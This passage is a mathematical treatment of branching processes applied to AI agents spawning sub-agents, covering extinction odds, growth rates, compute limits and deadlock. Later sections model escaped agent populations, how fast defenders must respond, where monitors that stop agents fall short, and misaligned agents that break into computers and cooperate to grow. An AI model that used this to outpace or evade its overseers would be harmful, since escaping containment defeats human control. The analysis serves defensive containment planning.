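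An operator with a log can put the recorded shares directly into f instead of choosing a named distribution. For the invented log of 200 finished agents, whose mean was 1.3, these shares give q ≈ 0.80, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean gives 0.58. The estimate from the log is uncertain, because 200 agents from only 10 trees can't rule out a true mean below one, in which case q would be 1.

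When m is only slightly above one, the mean and variance are nearly enough. Allen derives the approximation

q ≈ e^(−2(m − 1)/variance).

For a Poisson distribution with m = 1.05, the approximation gives 0.909, and the exact value is 0.906. At m = 1.5 it gives 0.51 instead of 0.42, which is too inaccurate to replace the iteration.

A spawning tree can be certain to die out even when agents average more than one child, if whole generations do well or badly together. Suppose agents average 2.5 children in generations when a shared service works and 0.3 when it fails, and each generation has an even chance of either. The average of the two means is 1.4, but one good generation and one bad one multiply the expected population by 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The population therefore shrinks by about 13% per generation, and the tree eventually dies out. Allen makes the general point that the geometric mean,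 which is always below the ordinary average, determines survival in a changing environment.

### Many roots

If k root agents start independent trees, the chance that all of them die out is qᵏ. With the Poisson distribution of the running example, ten trees all die out about once in 6,000 attempts. With a negative binomial distribution of the same mean, they all die out half the time. A team that runs a system with the negative binomial distribution on ten tasks and sees every tree die out has therefore learned little about whether m is above one. The team would need 43 independent trials to have a 95% chance of starting at least one tree that keeps growing.

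The same formula applies in the middle of a tree, because a generation of ten agents is equivalent to ten new roots. Once a tree in the running example has ten agents in one generation, it almost certainly won't die out without intervention. With the negative binomial distribution, a tree with ten agents in one generation still has an even chance of dying out.

Roots that depend on the same server or have the same faulty instructions aren't independent. Suppose that on half of all days every tree is sure to die out, and on the other half each dies out with probability 0.4. The average q is 0.7, so assuming independence would put the chance that ten trees all die out at 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the ten trees start on the same day, the true chance is just over 50%, because on half of all days they are all sure to die out. Ten trials spread over ten days would give a better estimate of the average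 q than ten on one day.

### How large a tree gets before it ends

A subcritical tree always ends, but it can still be expensive. Its expected total size is the sum of the expected sizes of its generations:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The expected total number of agents in the tree is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9, and 100 at m = 0.99. When m is close to 1, a small error in measuring it can greatly change this total. If an operator measures m as 0.9 ± 0.1, the expected total could be as low as 5 agents or could be infinite.

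The average is also a poor guide to a typical tree. Roch's chapter gives the exact probability of each total size:

P(total = t) = (1/t) × P(t agents have t − 1 children between them).

A finished tree of t agents contains t − 1 children. The factor 1/t is needed because the order in which we list each agent's number of children matters. With two agents and one child, the list "1, 0" describes a root with one child that has none of its own. The list "0, 1" fails because a root with no children ends the tree before the second agent exists. For any list of t child counts that add up to t − 1, exactly one of the t starting points gives a valid tree when the list is read in a circle.

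By this formula, with a Poisson distribution of mean 0.9, 56% of trees have one or two agents. About 1.7% have more than 100, and those trees contain roughly a third of all the agents. A user who judges by the typical task would underestimate the bill, and a week without a large tree could cost much less than the next.

### When the mean is exactly one

At m = 1 extinction is still certain, but it is slow. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found that the chance of survival to generation n is about

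2/(variance × n).

The iteration shows why. Let sₙ = 1 − qₙ be the chance that generation n still has agents. When sₙ is small and m = 1, one step of the iteration gives approximately

sₙ₊₁ ≈ sₙ − (variance/2) × sₙ².

In each generation, sₙ falls by an amount proportional to its square, so the drops become very small as sₙ shrinks. 1/sₙ grows by about half the variance per generation, so after many generations it is close to (variance × n)/2.

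For a Poisson distribution with mean one, the variance is also one, so about 4% of trees are alive at generation 50. The expected size of that generation is one agent across all trees, so the surviving trees must average about 25 agents in that generation. *A 2-spine Decomposition of the Critical Galton-Watson Tree and a Probabilistic Proof* (Ren, Song and Sun, 2017) gives a new proof that the sizes of surviving generations approach an exponential distribution, in which many are moderate and a few are several times the average. A higher variance leaves fewer but larger surviving trees. With a dispersion of 0.1 and a mean of one, the variance is 11, about 0.4% of trees reach generation 50, and the survivors average about 275 agents in that generation.

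When m is below one, the chance of survival falls much faster. *On explicit form of the Kolmogorov constant in the theory of Galton-Watson* (2022) studies another of Kolmogorov's results: if the variance is finite, the chance of surviving to generation n is approximately proportional to mⁿ for large n. At m = 0.9 with a Poisson distribution, only about 0.1% of trees reach generation 50. Those trees have an average of just under six agents in that generation, and the average is almost the same for trees that survive to later generations.

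At m = 1, every tree is finite, but the expected total number of agents is infinite because large trees don't become rare fast enough. In the Poisson case, about 8% of trees have more than 100 agents and 0.8% have more than 10,000, so multiplying the size by 100 reduces the share of trees that exceed it by only a factor of ten. The average size of recorded trees won't converge however many the operator records, because eventually one tree will be large enough to raise it noticeably.

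### Why finished trees look subcritical

In a supercritical system, a team that studies only trees that ended by themselves has a biased sample. A root's tree dies out only if the trees of all its children die out, so roots with many children are under-represented in that sample.

The size of the bias follows from the equation for q. The chance that a root has j children and that all their trees die out is p(j)qʲ. Dividing by q, the chance that the tree dies out at all, gives the offspring distribution inside finished trees:

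p′(j) = p(j)qʲ⁻¹.

In trees that die out, the mean number of sub-agents per agent is f′(q), the slope of the generating function at q. This slope is always below one in a supercritical process because the curve crosses the diagonal from above at q. For a Poisson distribution, the slope is m × q. In the running example, finished trees have a mean of 1.5 × 0.417 ≈ 0.63 sub-agents per agent and an average total of 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 agents. They look small and safe, although 58% of the trees the system starts would grow without limit.

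Finished trees are even more misleading in the two-attempt example. With an approval rate of 0.75, the probabilities of zero, one and two children are 0.0625, 0.375 and 0.5625. In finished trees they are reversed to 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.0625, which are the probabilities for an approval rate of 0.25. Someone who looked only at finished trees would conclude that the software approves one attempt in four instead of three.

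Roch proves that supercritical trees that die out have the same probability distribution as trees from the matching subcritical process. For example, Poisson distributions with means of 1.5 and 0.63 produce finished trees with the same sizes, shapes and depths in the same proportions, so no statistical test on those trees alone can distinguish the two, however many trees are observed. Epidemiologists face the same problem after a small outbreak ends. Waxman and Nouvellet (2019) studied the symmetry between the two cases in *Sub- or supercritical transmissibilities in a finite disease outbreak*. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* notes that researchers often link the final size of an outbreak to a mean below one, though a mean above one can also produce finished outbreaks.

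The usual remedy for counting parents too early is to select only finished agents. This is still sound as long as the agents come from every tree, including trees that are still running or that somebody stopped. In the running example, root agents average 1.5 children across all trees, but 0.63 in trees that die out and 2.1 in the rest.

Ordinary record-keeping can remove the growing trees from the data. Suppose a company starts 1,000 trees with the running example's probabilities and stops any tree that reaches a spending limit set so high that only growing trees reach it. About 417 trees end by themselves and 583 hit the limit. If an analyst discards the 583 as failed runs before estimating m, the estimate will be 0.63. The analyst would have reason to question so many failures, but with the negative binomial only about 68 trees would hit the limit, and these could pass for occasional faults.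 The other 932 would end by themselves and give an estimate of 0.69.

The missing evidence is the number of trees that started but didn't end. In a subcritical system, the share of trees still alive falls towards zero with each generation, so almost none should reach a high generation limit. In a supercritical system, the share levels off at 1 − q, the probability that a tree never dies out. In the running example, it is within half a percentage point of that level by generation 10.

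## Calculating how fast a surviving tree grows

The expected size of generation n, mⁿ, is an average over all trees, with dead trees counted as zero. It therefore understates the average size of generation n among the 58% of trees in the running example that keep growing.

### The average over survivors

To find the average over living trees, divide mⁿ by the share of trees still alive at generation n. For the invented running example, with a Poisson number of children and a mean of 1.5, this gives:

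| Generation | Average over all trees | Trees still alive | Average over living trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 77.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 68.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 64.4% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 60.5% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 58 | 58.5% | 99 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 58.3% | 5,700 |

Between generations 1 and 2, the average over living trees rises by 69%, although m is only 1.5. This is because small trees are the most likely to die, and removing them raises the average. By generation 10, few trees are still dying, and the average grows by almost exactly 50% per generation. An operator who looks only at the first few generations of trees that are still running will overestimate m.

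The average over all trees is the right figure for a budget, because a thousand requests lead to an expected 58,000 agents in generation 10 however unevenly those agents are distributed among the trees. For a tree known to have reached generation 10, a better estimate is 99 agents in that generation. Under the negative binomial distribution with the same mean, only 7% of trees survive that long, so the estimate for a surviving tree is about 830.

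### Early luck and the limit theorem

Surviving trees also differ greatly from one another. Divide the size of a tree's generation n by mⁿ, and the ratio jumps about in the first generations and then settles. Write W for the value it settles to. For large n,

size of generation n ≈ W × mⁿ.

W is zero for a tree that dies out and a positive constant for a tree that survives. The constant differs from tree to tree. If W = 2, the tree stays about twice as large as mⁿ.

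The early generations mostly determine W because they contain so few agents. One extra child changes a generation of three agents far more than a generation of 3,000. The proof in Roch's chapter *Branching Processes* shows that generation n adds (offspring variance)/mⁿ⁺¹ to the variance of the ratio. In the running example, these amounts are 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on. They sum to 2, and the first five generations contribute 87% of that.

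A formula for the distribution of W exists for only a few offspring distributions. *Computing the density of the Kesten–Stigum limit in supercritical Galton–Watson processes* (Cortinovis, Hautphenne and Massei, 2026) presents a numerical method for any offspring distribution with a maximum number of children. It also describes an older, less flexible method, which fits a generalised gamma distribution to the moments of W. Fitted to the running example, this distribution puts W between about 0.14 and 4.65 for nine in ten surviving trees. Multiplying by 1.5²⁰ gives a prediction interval for generation 20 of roughly 470 to 15,500 agents. The largest trees in that interval are more than 30 times the size of the smallest, although all have the same m.

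Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found the exact condition under which mⁿ is the right scale for surviving trees. If L is the number of children of one agent, the average of L log L must be finite, which means very large families must be rare enough. A finite variance is sufficient. *Supercritical Superprocesses* (2017) states that when the condition fails, the ratio of size to mⁿ goes to zero even for trees that survive. The condition fails, for example, if an agent has k children with probability proportional to 1/(k² (log k)²) for k ≥ 2. The mean is then finite, but the average of L log L is not.

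Real software always limits the number of children per agent, and any such limit satisfies the condition. But the formula can still be misleading for a long time. Suppose agents usually average 0.5 children, but one agent in 1,000 starts 1,000. The offspring mean is again about 1.5, yet only about one tree in 500 ever contains an agent with 1,000 children, and the rest behave as though m were 0.5 and soon end.

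### From generations to minutes

The growth rate per minute depends on m and on the generation time, which is the delay between a parent's start and its children's. The Euler–Lotka equation relates all three. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) derives the equation for human populations and then applies it to epidemics. The argument also applies to agents.

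Let B(t) be the number of agents that start in minute t, and let g(a) be the share of children that start a minutes after their parent. The agents that started a minutes ago number B(t − a), and each has m × g(a) children in the present minute on average. Adding up over all delays gives

B(t) = m × [B(t − 1)g(1) + B(t − 2)g(2) + …].

If the number of starts grows steadily at rate r per minute, then B(t − a) = B(t) × e^(−ra). Substituting this and dividing both sides by B(t) gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

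1 = m × [g(1)e^(−r) + g(2)e^(−2r) + g(3)e^(−3r) + …].

The equation includes the factor *e*^(−*ra*) because the population was smaller *a* minutes ago, so fewer parents are now reaching age *a*. A spreadsheet can solve for *r* by trial and error. *Moments of general time dependent branching processes with applications* (2018) gives the continuous-time version, in which members can have children at any age. A supercritical process that doesn't die out grows exponentially at the rate *r* that solves the equation.

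If every child starts exactly T minutes after its parent, the equation reduces to 1 = m × e^(−rT). Then r = ln m / T, and

doubling time = ln 2 / r = T × ln 2 / ln m.

With m = 1.5 this is 1.71 × T. The following figures all belong to the running example:

| When children start | Average delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| When the parent ends | 10 minutes | 17.1 minutes |
| All after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
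| Evenly spread over the parent's life | 5 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| All after 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Early spawning matters as much to the speed of growth as frequent spawning. If children started only when the parent ended, m would have to be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, to produce a doubling time of 3.4 minutes. The delays before children start are shorter when an agent splits its task at once and launches all its children together than when it waits for each answer before starting the next child.

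Delays don't affect whether a tree ends. In *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, Dushoff and Park (2021) call r the speed of an epidemic and the average number of new cases per case its strength. They point out that r = 0 and a strength of one are the same threshold. With m = 0.9, spawning earlier only makes the expected population shrink faster. It halves every 13 minutes with 2-minute delays and every 66 minutes with 10-minute delays.

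Growth is faster when the delays vary, so spreading children evenly over the parent's life gives a slightly shorter doubling time than starting them all after 5 minutes. Wallinga and Lipsitch explain that early children soon have children of their own, which more than makes up for the late ones.

An operator who sees only a rising count of agents can work backwards from the doubling time to m. Suppose the count doubles every 10 minutes and the average delay is 5 minutes. If all delays are equal, m is 1.41. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, m is 1 + 5r, or 1.35. Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that equal delays always give the highest possible m for a given growth rate and average delay. The gap can be much larger when the population grows a lot within one average delay. For hepatitis C, they calculate 2.9 new cases per case with exponential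 delays and 6.8 with equal ones.

The delays have to come from a log, and they should be pooled across parents before averaging. Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton (2022), in *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics*, define g by pooling all the children of a group of parents and picking one at random. If one parent starts nine children after 1 minute and another starts one child after 9 minutes, the pooled average delay is 1.8 minutes. Averaging within each parent first would give 5 minutes and make growth look far too slow. Only finished parents should count, as when measuring m.

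### The time to reach a given size

Setting W × mⁿ equal to a size K and solving for n gives

n ≈ (log K − log W) / log m.

With W = 1, the running example takes 22.7 generations to reach 10,000 agents, so generation 23 is the first with an expected size above that. If children start when their parents end, generation 23 begins after 3.8 hours. Reaching 20,000 takes one more doubling time, about 17 minutes.

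Luck affects these times less than it affects the sizes, because the times depend on W only through its logarithm. Given the interval for W, nine in ten surviving trees reach 10,000 agents between generations 19 and 28, or 3.2 to 4.7 hours after the root starts.

If each agent starts its children after 2 minutes, the expected number of agents running at once passes 10,000 after 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the earlier wait. Each agent still lasts 10 minutes, so five generations run at the same time, and together they have 2.6 times as many agents as the newest generation alone.

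The only simulation of this kind in the AI literature seems to be in *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of containment. With an offspring mean of 3, populations that escaped reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations, which takes under two hours with 10-minute generations and 22 minutes with 2-minute ones. The formula gives 10.5 generations for W = 1, so the simulation adds little beyond confirming that random variation doesn't slow a growing population much. The study also notes that the time a defender has to act grows with the logarithm of the population the defender will tolerate. Raising a danger level from 10,000 agents to 20,000 therefore gives the defender 17 more minutes in the slower version of the running example and 3.4 more in the faster one.

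What matters for a human response is growth between the alert and the first effective action. Suppose an alert goes off at 100 agents and the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to act. With 10-minute delays the population has grown to about 340 agents, which an engineer can still inspect one by one. With 2-minute delays it has grown to almost 44,000. An engineer would need to act within about 11 minutes to keep it below 1,000, so in the faster case the first response has to be automatic. (All these times assume enough compute to run every agent.)

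The action also needs to be strong enough. If the engineer stops every running agent, growth ends. If the engineer only restricts new spawns, the existing agents still have some children. When 10,000 agents have yet to spawn, reducing m to 0.5 leads to another 10,000 agents on average before the population dies out, and reducing it to 0.9 leads to another 90,000.

An automatic monitor that stops each suspicious agent has a different weakness, because it can't prevent the children an agent started before it was stopped. Favero and colleagues show the same limit in epidemics, where isolating people once they have symptoms can't bring the number of new infections per case below the number they caused beforehand. In the running example, a monitor might stop every agent at 3 minutes old. If children start when the parent would have ended, the monitor prevents them all. If they start evenly over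 the parent's life, m falls to 0.45 and the tree soon dies out. If they all start when the parent is 2 minutes old, m is still 1.5 and the monitor doesn't slow growth. The monitor also shortens the delays, since only early children remain, so the operator has to measure them again before inferring m from a growth rate. Refusing a fixed share of spawn requests at random lowers m without changing the delays.

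### When conditions change for every agent at once

So far m has been constant over time. A new model version, an outage or a change in approvals can alter m for every agent at once. The population may then be certain to die out even though its expected size keeps growing, as with the shared service that sometimes fails.

Take an invented case in which m is 2.4 or 0.4, with equal chance in each generation, and all agents in a generation share the same value. The average m is 1.4, so the expected size grows by 40% per generation and is about 840 agents by generation 20. But one good generation and one bad one multiply the population by 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96. What decides survival is the average logarithm of m:

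½ × ln 2.4 + ½ × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.02.

Buraczewski and Dyszewski (2017) state in *Precise large deviation estimates for branching process in random environment* that a population of this kind is certain to die out if the average logarithm of m is zero or less, and otherwise has some chance of surviving. The rule uses logarithms because successive values of m multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Over many generations, that sum is close to the number of generations times the average logarithm.

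The expected size keeps growing because of a few histories with unusually many good generations. About 2% of histories have 15 or more good generations out of the first 20, but they account for 94% of the expected size at generation 20. In a history with ten good and ten bad generations, the expected size is 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66 of an agent.

This happens only if the agents share the same conditions. If each agent independently had a mean of 2.4 or 0.4, the differences would average out within every large generation. The tree would then be an ordinary Galton–Watson process with m = 1.4, and about 35% of trees would survive.

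A population that is certain to die out can still grow very large first. Buraczewski and Dyszewski cite a result by Afanasyev for populations whose average log m is negative. The chance that such a population ever exceeds a large size t falls in proportion to t^(−α), where α is the positive number for which the average of m^α equals one. Here α is about 0.05, so a population that passes 100 agents has roughly a four in five chance of also passing 10,000. The operator could therefore face an enormous bill or run out of compute before the tree dies out.

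The average m is the right figure for the expected total cost of many systems whose conditions vary independently, such as those of a provider's customers who all use different models and set their own approval rules. A small sample of these systems will still usually cost less than expected, because it is likely to miss the few that have long runs of good generations. The average logarithm of m is the right figure for the survival of one system, or of many that depend on the same model and servers. If good and bad generations alternate by design, the product of the means is still what matters.

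To estimate the average logarithm, an operator can measure m separately for each period and average the logarithms. If agents give up on children they can't start during an outage, m is low for that period. If no agent in a whole generation manages to spawn, m is zero and the tree ends. If agents instead wait and start the same children later, m stays the same and the outage only lengthens the generation time.

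Close to the threshold, it is hard to tell whether the average logarithm is positive or negative. In the example with 2.4 and 0.4, the logarithm is about 0.9 above or below its average in each generation. Distinguishing an average of −0.02 from zero with 95% confidence would therefore take about 7,400 generations, or 51 days of continuous running at 10 minutes per generation.

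## Adding limited compute and cooperation between agents

The growth figures so far assume that every child starts as soon as its parent asks for it. Compute is limited, so a large population must eventually affect its own growth. The simplest way to model this is to let the offspring mean, m(N), depend on the number of live agents, N. *Linking Population-Size-Dependent and Controlled Branching Processes* (2023) points out that such a process differs from a Galton–Watson process only in that the offspring distribution changes with population size.

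If m(N) falls as N rises, it may cross one. The population then tends to grow when it is below the crossing point and shrink when above it. Ecologists call this point the carrying capacity and usually write it as K. For agents, however, K is the number that the available compute can run at once, which can be far from the crossing point, so "settling size" is a safer name for the N at which m(N) = 1.

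### The logistic equation and its branching counterpart

The standard description of growth that levels off is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/S),

where r is the growth rate of a small population and S is the settling size. When N is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is exponential. At half the settling size, each agent contributes half as much growth as it did at the start, and at S growth stops.

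The equation leaves out chance, so a population that starts above zero can never die out. Lambert (2005), in *The branching process with logistic growth*, adds chance. Each member of his population has offspring and dies naturally at constant rates. It can also die from competition, at a rate of c times the number of other members, so the total rate of competition deaths among n members is cn(n − 1). Competition deaths are negligible in a small population and dominate in a large one. A machine that runs out of memory and kills one agent to make room for another would behave roughly like this.

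*Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012) gives the settling size as about (birth rate − natural death rate)/competition rate when offspring arrive one at a time. Suppose the agents in the running example have random lifetimes averaging 10 minutes, which makes their natural death rate 0.1 per minute, and each starts children at a rate of 0.15 per minute. With a competition rate of 0.000015, the settling size is 0.05/0.000015, or about 3,333 agents.

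Most agent software lets running agents continue when it reaches capacity, though. It can refuse the next child, queue it, or start it and let every agent run more slowly. These choices have different effects on m and on whether the tree ever ends.

### Refusing children

Suppose there is compute for 10,000 agents, and the software refuses a growing share of requests as it fills up. For the running example, let

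m(N) = 1.5(1 − N/10,000).

If each new child picks one of the 10,000 slots at random and fails to start when the slot is taken, the mean number of children that start per agent is m(N) = 1.5(1 − N/10,000), where N is the number of agents running. The population settles where m(N) equals one, which is at N = 3,333, a third of capacity. In general it settles at K(1 − 1/m), where K is the number of slots and m is the mean with no crowding. With 10,000 slots, that is 909 agents if m is 1.1 and 6,667 if m is 3.

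If the software approves every request until all 10,000 slots are full and then starts refusing, the population rises to about 10,000. Under both rules, the software must refuse one attempt in three to keep the population level, because each agent on average tries to start 1.5 children and can have only one.

Measuring m on a busy system can therefore be misleading. If only working children are counted, the mean will be about one however many the agents try to spawn, and the system will seem to stay at the threshold on its own. If the operator then doubles the compute, growth resumes. Counting attempts per agent reveals the demand hidden by refusals, provided the log marks repeated attempts. Agents that keep asking until the software approves them are in effect waiting in a queue.

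In the running example, the population approaches 3,333 smoothly, and near the end each generation halves the remaining gap. With a much higher mean number of children, the population can overshoot. If m(N) = 3.2(1 − N/10,000), generations eventually alternate between about 5,130 and 7,995 agents, because most attempts to spawn fail in a large generation, and the next generation is then small enough that too many succeed. These swings depend on the agents in each generation starting at the same time, and are weaker or absent when start times are scattered.

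To measure how m depends on N in a real system, an operator can group finished agents by how many others were running while they worked, then calculate the mean number of sub-agents spawned per agent in each group. Busy hours may also have the hardest tasks, so it is best to compare agents that worked on similar tasks.

### Queueing children

A queue limits the number of agents running at once but leaves m unchanged. A system with eight slots and 10-minute jobs finishes 48 agents an hour. If each agent spawns 1.5 children on average, those 48 agents add 72 requests, so the backlog grows by 24 an hour. After ten hours, 240 children are waiting, and a new one will wait five hours for a slot.

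The growth is linear, not exponential, because children in the queue can't have children until they run. The queue affects when agents run but not how many there will eventually be, so the extinction probability in the running example is still 0.42. Once 24 children are waiting, the chance that the tree will ever finish by itself is below one in a billion, since the trees of all 24 would have to die out.

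A graph of live agents would not show this, because the count would stay at eight while the remaining work kept growing. If the operator noticed after ten hours and cut m to 0.5, each of the 240 waiting children would still lead to an average of two agents, including itself, so clearing the queue would take another ten hours.

Real software may combine queues with refusals. According to *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* from OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, each session that spawns children can run eight at once by default, and accepted children beyond that wait for a slot. A separate limit allows five active children per session, so on the default settings the software should refuse a sixth child before it needs the queue. Because both limits apply per session, neither caps the total number of agents in a tree. All the agents share the resources of one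 process, so a large enough tree could slow them all down without filling a queue.

### Running everything more slowly

Suppose there is enough compute to run 10,000 agents at full speed, and when there are more, they all share it equally. With 20,000 agents, each job takes 20 minutes instead of 10. The system still finishes 1,000 agents a minute, and these start 1,500 children, so the live population grows by 500 a minute. The backlog grows as fast as it would with a queue, but it now consists of partly finished agents that all take up memory.

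Slowing may also raise or lower m. If the software stops every agent after 10 minutes, an agent running at half speed does half its work and, if it spawns at an even pace, starts half as many children. In the running example, m falls to one at 15,000 agents and the population levels off there, but a third of each agent's work is left undone. If parents instead replace slow children, m rises. Replacing a fifth of the children would raise it from 1.5 to 1.8, and if the abandoned children keep running, they slow the others further and cause more replacements. OpenClaw, for instance, doesn't automatically cancel children when their parent times out.

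The next table compares the outcomes for the running example with compute for 10,000 agents.

| When compute runs short | Live agents | Children per agent | Children waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a rising share of requests | Settle near 3,333 | Falls to 1 | None |
| Refuse only when full | Stay near 10,000 | Falls to 1 | None |
| Queue | Stay at 10,000 | 1.5 | 500 more each minute |
| Slow every agent | 500 more each minute | 1.5, unless deadlines or replacements change it | None |

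### Deadlock

In the running example, parents hand over work and don't wait for the results. If parents instead keep their slots while they wait, a queue can deadlock the whole system. Suppose eight agents fill all eight slots, and each starts a child and waits for its report. The children can't run until a parent finishes and frees a slot, and no parent can finish until its child reports.

An ordinary tree can cause a deadlock. If eight root agents start together with the running example's probabilities, the chance that all eight have at least one child is 0.777⁸, or about 13%. The total risk is higher, because a root that finishes gives its slot to a queued child, which may then start a child and wait as well.

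Waiting parents reduce the system's output even before a full deadlock. When they hold six of the eight slots, only two agents are working, and the system finishes 12 jobs an hour instead of the 48 it would finish with all eight working. The number of live agents is the same in both cases, so an operator should also monitor how many jobs finish each hour.

One remedy is for a parent to release its slot while it waits and queue for another when the child reports. Another is to give children a separate set of slots from their parents, as OpenClaw does. If the depth of the tree is limited, the deepest agents have no children to wait for, so they can finish, then the layer above them can finish, and so on up to the root. In OpenClaw, the children of a nested agent use that agent's own slots, and the call that starts a child returns without waiting for the child's work. Refusing to start the child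 also avoids the problem, as long as the parent can then do the work itself.

### Why a population at capacity still dies out

A population that refusals hold near 3,333 agents is certain to die out eventually if every agent can end without children. When m is one and the number of children is Poisson, an agent has no children with probability 0.37. The chance that 3,333 agents are all childless in the same generation is about e^(−3,333), which is tiny but not zero. Because the population can't grow, it runs a similar risk in every generation, and over unlimited time the event must happen. A supercritical tree with unlimited compute can avoid extinction because it keeps growing, which soon makes the chance of losing every agent at once negligible, even when added up over all future generations.

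Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, prove that a population eventually dies out under two assumptions. First, whenever the population is at or above some size K, its expected change is zero or negative. Second, the next change is the death of a single member with at least some fixed probability ε, whatever has happened so far. The first assumption means that a population at or above K always comes back below it. Each time it does, it has at most K − 1 members, so the chance that the next changes are all deaths until none is left is at least ε^(K−1). If the population doesn't die out, it reaches K again and later comes back below it, with at least the same chance of extinction each time. Since this can repeat without limit, the population eventually dies out. The proof needs no assumption about how long the members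 live or how they affect one another.

The second assumption matters in Lambert's process. If members die only from competition, the last one has no competitors and can't die, so the population fluctuates forever. If members can also die naturally, extinction is certain, and the expected time to it is finite however large the initial population. Agent systems often have something like a member that can't die, such as a scheduler that starts a new root agent every hour. Such a system will keep running even though the tree beneath each root will end.

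The length of the wait depends mainly on the settling size. The table gives the average wait for the running example in Lambert's form, where lifetimes are random with an average of 10 minutes, and agents have an average of 1.5 children each when there is no crowding. Each population starts at its settling size. The numbers are illustrative.

| Settling size | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|
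| 10 agents | 4.4 hours |
| 20 agents | 22 hours |
| 50 agents | 5 months |
| 100 agents | 3,500 years |

The wait for extinction grows roughly exponentially with the settling size because the population has to shrink to zero while m is above one, which tends to make it grow again. Each extra agent in the settling size adds another unlikely step to that decline, and the probabilities of the steps multiply.

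The average time to extinction is much shorter when the uncrowded mean is closer to one. With a settling size of 100, lowering that mean from 1.5 to 1.1 cuts the average from 3,500 years to about nine days. *Extinction in a self-regulating population with demographic and environmental noise* (2008) found the same pattern, with lifetimes becoming exponentially shorter as the mean approaches one. Very close to that threshold, Foxall (2018), in *Extinction time of the logistic process*, finds a range where the time to extinction grows only like the square root of the capacity, rather than exponentially.

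*Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* warns that an average time to extinction can mislead. For populations like those in the table, extinction times are approximately exponentially distributed, so about 63% of populations die out before the average time and about 5% last more than three times as long.

Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, follow such a population from its first member to its extinction. Crowding hardly affects a small population, so the probability of dying out early is nearly the same as if there were no limit. If the population survives this early stage, it approaches its settling size in a time proportional to the logarithm of that size, stays nearby for a time exponential in that size, and then declines to extinction, again in logarithmic time.

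In a simple case from the article, each member either splits into two or leaves no offspring. The chance of splitting is K/(K + N), so the mean number of offspring is 2K/(K + N) and the population settles around K. The expected time before the population falls to half of K is at least e^(K/96) generations. For K = 1,000, this bound is about 33,000 generations (the article gives 20,000, which doesn't match its formula). With 10-minute generations, the bound is almost eight months, and doubling K raises it to over 20,000 years.

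An operator can't rely on chance extinction to end a large population. The population at 3,333 starts and finishes about 20,000 agents an hour for as long as conditions stay the same, and it will almost certainly end because somebody stops it, a server fails or a new model version has a lower m. Hamza and colleagues similarly conclude that animal populations of a few thousand are in more danger from trends and changing environments than from chance deaths. Only a small population, with a settling size of perhaps 10 or 20, is likely to die out by chance within a day or so.

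### When more agents make each agent more successful

Crowding lowers m, but cooperation can raise it. Agents that share their discoveries may each achieve more in a group of 500 than in a group of five. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A strong Allee effect produces a threshold size below which populations shrink and above which they grow, even when their members are identical.

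Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Their N counts these separate systems, not sub-agents. The equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ).

Here τ is the average length of one attempt to add members, and p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N members succeeds. After a success, each existing member adds κ new ones on average. During each attempt the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders shut them down. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

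If agents work alone, the success probability p(N) is the same at every population size N. The population then grows only if each agent is capable enough, and adding agents doesn't help because it increases gains and losses in the same proportion. If agents cooperate, p(N) can start below μ/κ and rise above it as N increases.

To obtain a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that are still unsolved, so the probability of failure falls exponentially with depth. But each level also multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work required rises exponentially with depth. Together these mean that the probability of failure falls as a power of the work done. If N members do N times as much useful work as one, then

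1 − p(N) = (1 − p(N₀)) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where N₀ is a population size at which somebody has measured the success rate. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, determines how much a larger group helps.

In their example, 16 agents succeed with probability 0.10, growth requires 0.20, and β is 0.035. All three numbers are illustrative. The failure probability has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, so

N = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

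Each doubling of the population multiplies the failure probability by 0.976, so success rises slowly, from 12% with 32 agents to 14% with 64, 16% with 128 and 18% with 256. The population would shrink in a test with 16 agents, but it would grow if it started with 500 copies of the same agents.

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs because the exponent, 1/0.035, is about 29. If growth needs a success rate of 0.25 instead of 0.20, the threshold rises from 463 to about 2,900. If 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold falls from 463 to about 240.

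The threshold for growth also depends on how well the agents cooperate. Crawley and Tanaka calculate that if useful work grows only as N^0.72, because agents duplicate one another's efforts, the threshold is about 1,714 agents. If a shared bottleneck limits the total work, the threshold is about 550 in their example, but with β below 0.026 no population is large enough to grow. If extra agents get in one another's way and can't stand idle, the population can grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. The upper figure is a settling size like the one in the logistic model, because populations just below it grow and those just above it shrink.

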